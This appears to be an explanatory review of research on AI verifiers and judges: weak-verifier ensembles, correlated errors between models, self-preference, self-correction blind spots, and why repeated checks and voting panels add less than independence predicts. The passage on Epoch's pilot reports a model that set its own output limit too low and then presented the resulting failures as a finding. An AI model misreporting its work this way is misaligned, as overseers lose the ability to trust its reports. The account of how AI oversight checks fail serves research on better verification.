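Several verifiers together may be reliable even if none of them is reliable alone. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, a system that combines the judgments of many weak verifiers into one score. A preliminary comparison used 33 verifiers with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Some were language models prompted to act as judges, and others were reward models, which developers train to score answers. Llama 3.3 70B wrote many candidate answers to each question, and the combined score determined which one to return.

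The simplest way to combine verifiers is to average their scores, but this gives the worst verifier as much influence as the best. In one study, the success rates of individual verifiers differed by as much as 37.5 points. Weighting the verifiers using a full answer key improved results by up to 11.2 points over a plain average. However, a full key would make the verifiers unnecessary, and when the weights came from only 1% of the key's labels, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average.

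Weaver gets around the shortage of labels by estimating each verifier's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others. After discarding the least informative verifiers and converting the remaining scores to pass or fail, it assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent once the true status of an answer is fixed. If $Y$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $S_i$ and $S_j$ are two verifiers' verdicts, then

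$$\Pr(S_i, S_j) = \sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} \Pr(S_i \mid Y=y)\,\Pr(S_j \mid Y=y)\,\Pr(Y=y).$$

The left side can be counted without knowing which answers are correct. Weaver fits the accuracies to these equations for all pairs of verifiers at once.

The accuracy of verifiers can sometimes be calculated from how often they agree. Suppose half the answers are correct, and each of three verifiers is better than chance and equally accurate on correct and wrong answers. If the first and second agree on 74% of answers, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%, their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 60%. These accuracies can then be used to weight their verdicts. A pass from the first verifier multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 9, while rejections from the second and third divide them by 4 and 1.5. An answer that only the first verifier passes therefore has odds of 1.5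 to 1, or a 60% chance of being correct, even though a majority vote would reject it.

Agreement rates alone aren't enough to estimate what share of the answers is correct, so Weaver also needs labels for about 1% of the questions. In these tests, that meant labeling every candidate answer to 5 to 10 questions.

Weaver averaged 87.7% on a set of reasoning and mathematics tests, using Llama 3.3 70B as the generator and verifiers no larger than that. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, scored about the same after extensive further training. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report improvements with Weaver of 14.5% over taking the generator's first answer and 13.5% over choosing its most common one. Running dozens of verifiers takes a lot of computing, so they also trained a single 400-million-parameter model to imitate the verifiers' combined score. It kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and cut the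 computing needed for verification by up to 99.97%.

These results show that weak verifiers can be good at picking the best of several answers, which is easier than deciding whether to trust one. Weaver always returns an answer, even when every candidate is wrong, so its success rate is a poor measure of its false-accept rate. The independence assumption is also a weakness, because verifiers that share a blind spot will miss the same errors, and the method will treat their agreement as a sign of accuracy. The method needs only 5 to 10 labelled questions, but someone has to be able to answer them.

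### Checking facts

A model can check an answer without solving the problem itself and comparing results. People can recognise a name they could not recall, and language models show a similar difference. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) studied how this difference arises by teaching eight open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, 150 invented facts that could not have been in their earlier training. One was that "Hoibalbali" cures a disease called "Blue Striped Axzazari". The study tested during training whether each model could state each fact, confirm it and reject a false alternative. It gave acceptance and rejection equal weight, because a model that accepts every claim would otherwise look accurate whenever most of the claims were true.

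All of the models learned to check the facts before they could state them. Partway through training, some could judge whether a fact was true with accuracy well above chance but could almost never state it. More exposure to the facts usually closed the gap. It reopened when the researchers trained the models on unrelated facts, because the ability to state the original facts collapsed while the ability to check them declined more slowly.

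Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern when they asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models about real share-index closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. Where little had been written about an event, the models could neither state the fact nor check it. With somewhat more coverage they could check it but not state it, and with plenty they could do both. So a model can be useful as a fact-checker on material that it has seen, but not often enough to recall. Its usefulness also depends on how plausible the errors are. For example, "London" is harder to reject than "Banana" as the capital of France.

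Facts that change are a particular problem. When the researchers retrained models on new answers to the same questions, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the new and the old one as correct. The training text didn't mention that the old answer no longer held, and real news often doesn't either. A verifier may therefore accept an out-of-date answer even if it would give the current one when asked directly.

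### Judging research proposals

In all of these tests, the researchers could look up the right answer. Much of the work that people might want AI to check has no answer key, and the evidence for that kind of work is much less favourable. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of AI safety experience scored them alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

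Before discussion, the experts' preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Discussion showed that in 17% of disagreements, one of the researchers had misread the proposal, and in 23% they had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise. Agreement rose to 68% for judgements that researchers made after discussion and with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues kept only those judgements in which the scores also differed by at least two points out of five. They estimate that an experienced researcher would match the label on 77% of the remaining 92 pairs.

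The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at low effort. The other models scored between about 41% and the mid-50s. With only 92 pairs, guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases, so the other models' scores are consistent with guessing, and Fable 5's best score is only just distinguishable from it.

Baig and colleagues also tested several models released after Fable 5, including Claude Opus 5, and none of them beat it, so there is little sign that newer models are catching up with the experts. In mathematics, by contrast, models have improved very quickly.

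Some of the models' mistakes had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. Removing the question improved accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. Better prompts might therefore reduce the shortfall.

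A commenter in LessWrong's discussion of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time to form a considered opinion. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. The objection is fair, and it applies to the labels as much as to the models, because a model that disagreed with a hurried expert might have been right and the test would still have marked it wrong. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a much larger set of 1,099 machine-learning proposals, reconstructed from papers submitted to the ICLR conference, but its labels are also expert opinion because they come from reviewers' scores.

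Models can do much better at research when they see results. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models a fixed research problem and let them design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. Across eight tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Opus 5.5 is newer than the models that Baig and colleagues tested, and designing experiments is a different skill from choosing between proposals. Still, the feedback probably matters a great deal, because a model that can run an experiment finds out when its guess was wrong, while a model judging a proposal has only the text to go on.

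## Do the generator and the verifier make the same mistakes?

Zhou and colleagues found that language models tend to check an answer by solving the problem themselves and comparing results. A verifier that works this way passes a wrong answer only if it reaches the same wrong answer itself. Its false-accept rate $a$ is therefore the product of two probabilities:

$$a = \Pr(\text{verifier wrong} \mid \text{generator wrong}) \times \Pr(\text{same wrong answer} \mid \text{both wrong}).$$

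In the earlier example, a generator and a verifier each get 80 of 100 questions right. Both fail on about 4 questions if their errors are unrelated, or on 10 if their errors overlap. If each question has four options, the pair with unrelated errors would choose the same wrong option on one or two questions. Suppose the pair with overlapping errors does so on 8.

| | Unrelated errors | Overlapping errors |
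|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 64 | 70 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 10 |
| Both wrong with the same answer | 1.3 | 8 |
| False-accept rate | 6.7% | 40% |
| False-reject rate | 20% | 12.5% |
| Accepted answers that are correct | 98.0% | 89.7% |
| Verifier gain (percentage points) | 18.0 | 9.7 |

The overlap nearly halves the gain, although the verifier solves the questions equally well in both cases. The verifier that shares the generator's mistakes also rejects fewer answers, 22 instead of about 35, so a user without ground truth might well prefer it.

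### Measuring the overlap

The simplest measure of overlap is how often two models agree, but accurate models often agree just because both are right. Two unrelated models that each get 95% of four-option questions right would agree on about 90% of them. The overlapping pair in the table agrees on only 78%, even though its errors coincide far more often than chance would predict.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement) that subtracts the agreement expected from accuracy alone:

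$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

The observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that the two models give the same answer if each picks an option according to its own stated probabilities, averaged over the set of questions $D$:

$$c_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \sum_{o \in O(x)} p_1(o)\,p_2(o).$$

Here $O(x)$ is the set of options for question $x$, and $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$ are the probabilities that the two models give to option $o$. The expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach:

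$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\,\bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1},$$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. CAPA is 0 for unrelated models, positive when they agree more than their accuracy predicts, and at most 1.

If each model in the table's overlapping pair always puts all its probability on one option, the observed agreement is 0.70 + 0.08 = 0.78. The expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 for the correct option plus 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 for the wrong ones, or 0.653. CAPA is then (0.78 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.37. The pair with 95% accuracy and unrelated errors scores 0, despite agreeing more often.

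An older measure, error consistency, counts two wrong answers as agreement even if they differ. It would be 0.38 for the overlapping pair whether or not the two models chose the same wrong options. CAPA would fall to 0.13 if the models chose different wrong options in all ten shared failures. This difference matters because a verifier that compares answers would pass no wrong answers in that case.

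Because CAPA uses probabilities, it is also less sensitive to near ties. If one model gives a question's two options probabilities of 51% and 49% and the other gives them 49% and 51%, their top choices differ, but their observed agreement is about 0.5 rather than 0.

CAPA's estimate of chance agreement assumes that unrelated models spread their wrong answers evenly over the options. But many questions have one tempting wrong option that could mislead two otherwise unrelated models, so we can't tell from a high score why the models' errors coincide. CAPA also needs questions with definite answers, and Goel and colleagues had no equivalent measure for free text such as proofs or reports.

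### Overlap between different models

Models often make the same errors, even when they come from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analysed exam-style multiple-choice answers from 71 models on Stanford's HELM leaderboard and 349 on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, which hosts open models. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong, which is the second factor in the false-accept formula. The average was 60% on HELM, against 33% for random choices. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, it was 42% against 13%. For a given number of questions that both models get wrong, a verifier that compares answers would therefore pass 1.8 times as many wrong answers on HELM as it would if errors were random, and 3.3 times as many on Hugging Face.

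Kim and colleagues then examined which features of a pair of models predicted how often they agreed when both were wrong. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, having the same developer added 6.6 percentage points and having the same architecture added 7.6. On HELM, having the same developer added only 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often. Picking a verifier from another company may therefore do little to reduce shared mistakes if both models are strong.

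Goel and colleagues found a similar trend using CAPA. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On two collections of questions, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. CAPA corrects for chance agreement, so the trend is not just the result of accurate models agreeing on correct answers.

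Both studies rely mainly on multiple-choice tests of models that are now old. In a smaller test, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the differences between their ratings and the human ratings had a correlation of roughly 0.65. But such ratings are subjective, and if a human rater is too harsh on a candidate, every model that rates the candidate fairly appears to make the same error.

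Forecasting is another task without a list of options. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. It cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but those figures come from other research, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Some of the models' correlation is unavoidable, because an unexpected outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

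More recently, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This test was also multiple-choice, but it suggests that newer models' mistakes still overlap, at least in a specialised field.

### Judges and models that resemble them

Overlapping errors also distort comparisons between generators. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and treated its answers as the answer key. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. The overstatement was often larger for models from the judge's own company. The judges also understated the accuracy of stronger models, which lost credit for every question they got right and the judge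 got wrong.

Goel and colleagues tested judges that read the answers they were grading, unlike the judges in that analysis. They used 8,707 questions that made sense with or without a list of options. Thirty-nine models answered them both as multiple choice and in free text, and nine open models judged the free-text answers without an answer key. The multiple-choice answers provided an independent measure of each model's accuracy and of its similarity to each judge.

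For all nine judges that Goel and colleagues tested, models more similar to the judge tended to get higher scores. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, judged 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B to be correct but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model got 51% right on the multiple-choice version and the smaller Qwen model only 41%. Part of the pattern reflected accuracy, since capable models resemble capable judges. But after the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. A judge can therefore favor similar models even when its own answers are excluded from the comparison.

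Differences between models can also be useful. In weak-to-strong training, a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels and often ends up outperforming it. The usual explanation is that the labels, though imperfect, bring out knowledge the strong model already had. Goel and colleagues tested whether the weaker model also contributes new knowledge, using 12 pairs of small open models on 15 language tasks. The strong models started at 75.1% accuracy, the weaker models scored 79.2% after training on the tasks, and the strong models reached 82.5% after learning from the weaker models' labels.

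The strong models improved most on tasks where they differed most from their supervisors. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but −0.35 after controlling for the difference in accuracy. To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers also trained each strong model on the true answers. On test questions that the supervisor got right but the model trained on true answers got wrong, the model trained on the supervisor's labels was right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute these successes to the supervisor's knowledge, since training on the true answers had not produced them.

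This suggests that a weaker verifier can be useful if it has knowledge that the generator lacks. But labelling training data is a different task from checking a finished answer, and the models had at most 9 billion parameters.

### Models that check their own work

The generator and verifier share the most mistakes when they are the same model. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared how models check their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from models in other families. The study tested 37 open models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine sets of problems, including Sudoku, competition mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science. The verifiers saw the problem and the proposed answer, and reasoned in writing before giving a verdict.

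The researchers scored each pair by its verifier gain. To test whether that score predicts a practical benefit, they had generators answer each question up to ten times, stopping once the verifier passed an answer. Pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more.

Checking answers from other model families produced the largest gains, and self-checking produced the smallest. As models became better at solving problems, they accepted more of their own wrong answers and more of those from their own family, but slightly fewer of those from other families. Their gains from checking other families grew with ability, but their gains from self-checking did not.

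Training models to reason had a similar effect. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after this training, which raised average solving accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. Afterwards, both families accepted more of their own errors and gained less from self-checking, but they became more useful for verifying other families' answers.

Some of the difference is because newer models already check their work while solving. Lu and colleagues searched the answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. A separate check adds little if the model has already corrected the errors it can detect.

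The researchers measured how similar 12 models' solutions were by comparing numerical representations of their meaning. Verifiers passed more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own. Among pairs from different families, the gain also fell as similarity rose.

Gains also depended on the type of problem, and were larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than for questions about facts, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as producing it. Matrix multiplication also gave smaller gains, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the lack of a shortcut for checking a product. The random-column test that Zhang and colleagues studied is such a shortcut, but it doesn't help a model that simply repeats the multiplication.

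These averages may exaggerate the harm from self-checking, because the verifiers in the three arrangements checked different generators. A strong model checking itself has to find a strong model's errors, which Zhou and colleagues showed are hard for any verifier to catch. It also has less room to improve, because most of its answers are already right. When it checks models from other families, many of them are weaker. Showing that a model is specifically lenient towards its own mistakes requires a comparison that separates leniency from these effects.

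Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, made that comparison with six small open models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, without knowing which model had written them. After adjusting for how readily each verifier accepted wrong answers and how convincing each generator's errors were, all six verifiers were still more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was their own. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high, depending on the model. A verifier that accepts 60% of another model's comparable errors would therefore accept between 78% and 93% of its own.

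When the models checked only their own answers, they accepted 71% of the wrong ones. Jin and colleagues tested whether the proposed answer had swayed them. They hid the answer and had the models solve the problem again, but in 79% of cases the models repeated the original error or gave an answer compatible with it. When the image was replaced with a similar one from another case, the models still accepted 66% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70% of the right ones. So the verdicts often didn't depend on the details that separated a right answer from a wrong one.

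Repeating the check did not solve the problem. When the model used its own verdicts to revise its answers over five rounds, it corrected between 1.5% and 5.9% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, while between 67% and 96% of them ended up both wrong and accepted. Medical images are a hard case, though. Five models had false-accept rates 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical questions than on general ones. Larger models might do better on both.

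### Errors that models can correct but don't

A model may also miss a mistake in its own output even though it is able to correct it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested for this by placing the same error either in the model's own unfinished reply or in the user's message. In one example, the statement that 1 + 1 is 3 was planted in the model's reply, and the model stopped there without correcting it, but it corrected the same statement when it came from the user.

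Tsui's "self-correction blind spot" is a ratio rather than a class of errors:

$$1 - \frac{\text{share corrected in the model's own reply}}{\text{share corrected in the user's message}}.$$

A model that corrects 80% of the errors in users' messages but only 28% of those in its own replies would score 65%, because the second rate is 65% lower than the first. Fourteen open models without reasoning training averaged 64.5% on problems ranging from trivial arithmetic to multi-step mathematics. Two commercial models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4, also showed the effect, scoring 52.5% and 41.4% respectively.

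Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, so the models often had the necessary knowledge but did not use it. This seems to favour having a fresh copy of a model review its work as if it came from someone else. But Tsui had inserted the errors in this test, and the models would not have made many of them themselves. When Tsui showed models mistakes they had actually made, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. A fresh review fixes the failure to look for errors, but it leaves most of the errors caused by gaps in the model's knowledge.

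The medical models show the same limit, since they reviewed their answers in a fresh context and still accepted most of their mistakes.

### Self-preference in newer models

Researchers have also measured self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own output more highly than its quality warrants. These studies cover newer commercial models, but their results conflict.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rank their own and one another's answers to medical questions. All eight ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. Neither the order of the answers nor knowledge of who wrote them explained the bias. Because the bias is measured against other AI judges' rankings, it doesn't show that the favoured answers were medically wrong.

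In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), only 8 of 20 models favoured their own output. Nine were biased against it, most strongly Claude Sonnet 4.5, and three showed almost no bias. *CAREBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to risks to children, used recent commercial models as both subjects and judges. It found no strong tendency for judges to be more lenient towards models from their own families.

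Poor judgement can also look like self-preference. A judge that can't tell which of two answers is right will sometimes choose its own wrong answer, but it might choose another model's wrong answer just as often. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected for this by using models of similar ability as a baseline. On a set of mathematics problems, the correction removed nearly 99% of the measured bias on average. Qwen2.5-72B still favoured itself, but its self-preference score fell from 54.1% to 20.0%. On multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, 7 of the 11 models tested still showed a significant preference for their own answers.

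A model can also misjudge its own work when it isn't comparing it with other work. The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so that 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then reported the failures as a key finding about those models. A second copy of Astra might notice the low limit if asked to inspect the set-up, but a copy that read only the write-up would have little reason to doubt the finding.

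The direction and size of the bias vary with the model and the task across the studies, so together they don't support a general rule that models favour themselves. A user would have to measure the bias for the particular judge and generator. Self-preference is also only indirect evidence about false acceptance. A judge could rank its own correct answers too high without accepting any wrong ones, or it could have no preference for its own work and still make the same mistakes as another model.

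### Why errors coincide

Nobody has separated the causes of overlapping errors. Goel and colleagues note that this would require a way to make models less similar without making them less capable. The available evidence rules out some simple explanations, though.

One possible explanation for the overlap is that some questions are hard for every model. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the answers of 37 models to more than 12,000 exam questions and found 160 that all of them got wrong. If the models had picked wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about that level to 100%. Where every model chose the same option, the answer key may have been wrong. For 98.4% of the questions on the Colombian law test, at least one of the 15 models was right. Questions that every model gets wrong are therefore too rare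 to explain most of the overlap, although there may be many more that most models get wrong. Goel and colleagues found only slightly greater similarity on harder questions.

Shared training data is a more likely cause, but the evidence is indirect. Davidson and colleagues found that models could neither state nor check facts that little had been written about. Models that different companies train on much the same public text probably have many of the same gaps, and may also learn the same popular misconceptions. Kim and colleagues' finding about shared architectures doesn't separate the effect of training data from that of architecture, because many of the models on the Hugging Face leaderboard are modified versions of a few others, and those with the same architecture often share much of their training data.

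Models can also inherit errors when developers train them on other models' outputs. Goel and colleagues tried to limit this effect by comparing only models from different developers, and the trend towards similar mistakes remained. This doesn't rule out inheritance, because a developer can train on a competitor's outputs. In Kim and colleagues' data, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

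Training towards similar goals may add to the overlap. Goel and colleagues found a stronger link between ability and similarity in models trained to follow instructions. Their preliminary results with Mamba, an alternative to the usual design, suggest that changing the architecture may not be enough to produce different errors.

The clearest causal evidence concerns the failure to look for mistakes. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however" in training examples. The median number per example was zero in five common instruction-following datasets, but 30 and 170 in two large datasets generated by reasoning models. Further training on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the self-correction blind spot by 76%. So models from different developers can share this weakness because they learned from polished answers that never show anyone correcting a mistake.

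## How much do additional verifiers help when errors are correlated?

A user who doesn't trust one verifier can run it again or add others, and there are two main ways to combine the verdicts. In a series, an output must pass every check. On a panel, a majority vote decides. A series lets through fewer wrong answers than a panel of the same size, but it also rejects more correct ones. Either arrangement would be very reliable with enough good verifiers whose errors were independent, but models share many of their errors, even when they come from different companies.

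### Requiring every check to pass

If errors are independent, every pass multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by the same factor. With $p$, $a$ and $r$ defined as before, the odds after $k$ passes are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} \times \left(\frac{1-r}{a}\right)^k.$$

Suppose half of the generator's answers are correct, and the verifier passes 30% of wrong answers and never rejects a correct one. Passing five independent checks multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by about 412, so 99.8% of the accepted answers are correct.

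This calculation gives every wrong answer the same 30% chance of passing each check. But some errors are obvious, and others pass nearly every time. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) works out what happens when the false-accept rate varies from error to error.

Suppose that out of 1,000 wrong answers, 800 contain obvious errors that pass a check 15% of the time, and 200 contain subtle errors that pass 90% of the time. The average false-accept rate is still 30%, but the first check passes 120 obvious errors and 180 subtle ones, so the subtle errors grow from a fifth of the wrong answers to three fifths. The second check passes 180 of the remaining 300, or 60%, and the third passes about 82% of those. About 148 wrong answers are left after three checks, compared with 27 if the errors had been independent. The pass rate rises, even though the verifier is unchanged,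 because the earlier checks remove most of the errors it is good at catching and leave mostly errors it tends to miss.

In general, the chance that a wrong answer passes $k$ checks is the average of $a^k$ over all the generator's errors, written $\mathbb{E}[a^k]$. If the verifier never refuses a correct answer, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[a^k]}.$$

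If $a$ varies, the average of $a^k$ is larger than the $k$-th power of the average for any $k$ above one. Assuming independence therefore gives the right result for one check but is too optimistic for two or more.

Han measures the variation by the correlation between two verdicts on the same wrong answer:

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(a)}{\bar a\,(1-\bar a)},$$

where $\bar a$ is the average false-accept rate. The correlation is 0 if all errors are equally hard to catch, and 1 if the verifier always passes some errors and never passes the others. Han's main example has a correlation of 0.3 and describes the spread of false-accept rates with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. As before, half of the generator's answers are correct and the average false-accept rate is 30%.

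| Checks passed | Correct answers among those accepted, if errors are independent | Correct answers among those accepted, with a correlation of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 91.3% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% |

In this example, 4.7% of the accepted answers are wrong after five checks, about 20 times as many as if the verifiers' errors were independent. After ten checks, the number wrong is about 3,000 times as high as it would be with independent errors. Getting 99% of accepted answers right takes 15 checks here, but would take only 4 if the errors were independent.

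More checks do eventually get rid of nearly all the errors here, because every error has some chance of being caught. A blind spot removes that possibility. If the verifier always passes a share $s$ of the generator's errors, then $\mathbb{E}[a^k]$ can never fall below $s$, and the share of accepted answers that are correct can never exceed

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,s}.$$

With $p$ at 50% and $s$ at 5%, the ceiling is 0.5/0.525, or about 95.2%, and even a thousand checks could not raise it. Such checks can multiply the odds that an answer is correct by at most $1/s$, which is 20 here, however good the verifier is at catching other errors. With $s$ still at 5%, the ceiling is 99.4% if 90% of the generator's answers are correct, but 69% if only 10% are.

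### When another check does harm

Real verifiers also reject some correct answers, and these losses add up with each check. Suppose a generator produces 500 correct answers and 500 wrong ones. Each check rejects 10% of the remaining correct answers at random. The verifier always passes 25 of the wrong answers, and each of the others has a 30% chance of passing each check. After four or five checks, about 92% of the remaining answers are correct. By then almost all the errors the verifier can catch are gone, so further checks remove mainly correct answers. The share of correct answers falls to 87% after ten checks and below half after 30.

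Adding checks can eventually make accepted answers less reliable even without a complete blind spot. In another of Han's examples, the verifier passes 67% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones on average, but both rates vary from answer to answer. The share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 50% to 69.0% after one check and 78.7% after five, then falls to 62.3% after 20. If the verifier's errors were independent across checks, the share after 20 would be almost 100%.

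Another check helps only if it passes a larger share of the remaining correct answers than of the remaining wrong ones. The first check in this example clearly does, but among answers that have already passed five checks, the sixth passes about 76% of the correct ones and 78% of the wrong ones. A user who looked only at the verifier's average error rates would have no reason to stop after five checks.

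These results come from mathematics and simulations, not measurements of real verifiers. Han tested the method on artificial data with known error rates and chose the correlation of 0.3 for illustration. Han also models the checks as interchangeable, which fits repeated runs of one verifier or several verifiers that share the same weaknesses. Language models have been found to become less accurate when asked to correct their own reasoning, which Han suggests is a real case of checks doing harm. But the comparison is loose because a model that revises an answer can introduce new mistakes, while a check can only accept or reject the answer.

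Verifiers with different weaknesses should catch more errors when used in series, since an error has to get past all of them. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) simulated four verifiers with independent blind spots. Requiring all four to approve an answer cut the combined blind-spot rate from 0.76 to 0.40. However, this takes four times as many verifier calls, and the simulation assumed an independence that real models seem to lack.

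### Letting a panel vote

The usual argument for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose an odd number $n$ of voters choose between two options, each is right with probability $q$, and their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right is

$$\sum_{j=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{j} q^j (1-q)^{n-j}.$$

If each voter's probability of being right, $q$, is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises with the number of voters and approaches 1. When voters are right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78.4% of the time in a panel of three, 90.1% in a panel of nine, and 97.4% in a panel of 21. If $q$ is below one half, larger panels do worse. With nine voters who are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right 27% of the time.

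When errors are correlated, each additional vote carries less information, because it partly repeats the others. One way to measure the loss is the effective number of verifiers, the number of fully independent verifiers that would carry as much information as the actual panel. Suppose each verifier's errors have variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair of verifiers has correlation $\rho$. The average of $n$ verifiers' errors then has variance

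$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr).$$

The average of $m$ independent verifiers' errors would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

If the correlation $\rho$ between verifiers' errors is 0, all $n$ votes count in full, and if it is 1, the whole panel counts as one vote. In between, the effective number of votes cannot exceed $1/\rho$, however large the panel. With a correlation of 0.3, a hundred verifiers are equivalent to fewer than 3.3 independent ones. In practice the correlation varies between pairs of verifiers, so researchers use the mean.

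### Nine judges worth two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first sentence in each pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. As the ground truth, Kohli used the most common of the 100 human labels that each pair already had.

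The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine votes were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of the pairs, while the best single model, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. Kohli estimated that judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% if they had voted independently.

A user wouldn't know in advance which model was best, and the panel did better than a model picked at random, which would average about 67.5% accuracy. But six of the nine models could have been removed with a gain in accuracy, and removing Gemini 2.5 Pro alone added 1.3 points. Larger panels wouldn't help much either, because five models were already equivalent to 1.96 independent votes on average, and at this correlation no panel could exceed about 2.6.

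Unanimous verdicts were also wrong far more often than they would have been if the models' errors were independent. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected under independence.

Kohli tried several ways to recover the lost independence. Changing the wording of the prompt, the order of the labels or the randomness of the models' answers left the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94. Using models from different companies made little difference, as each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined models from different families. A panel of the best model from each of the seven families was worth only 1.93 votes.

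Better ways of counting the votes helped little. Kohli tested a 1979 method that, like Weaver, estimates each judge's accuracy from patterns of agreement and assumes independent errors. It scored 70.7% on the sentence pairs, lower than a simple majority vote. Across the study's four datasets, the methods that gave stable results recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to correlation, even when given some of the correct answers.

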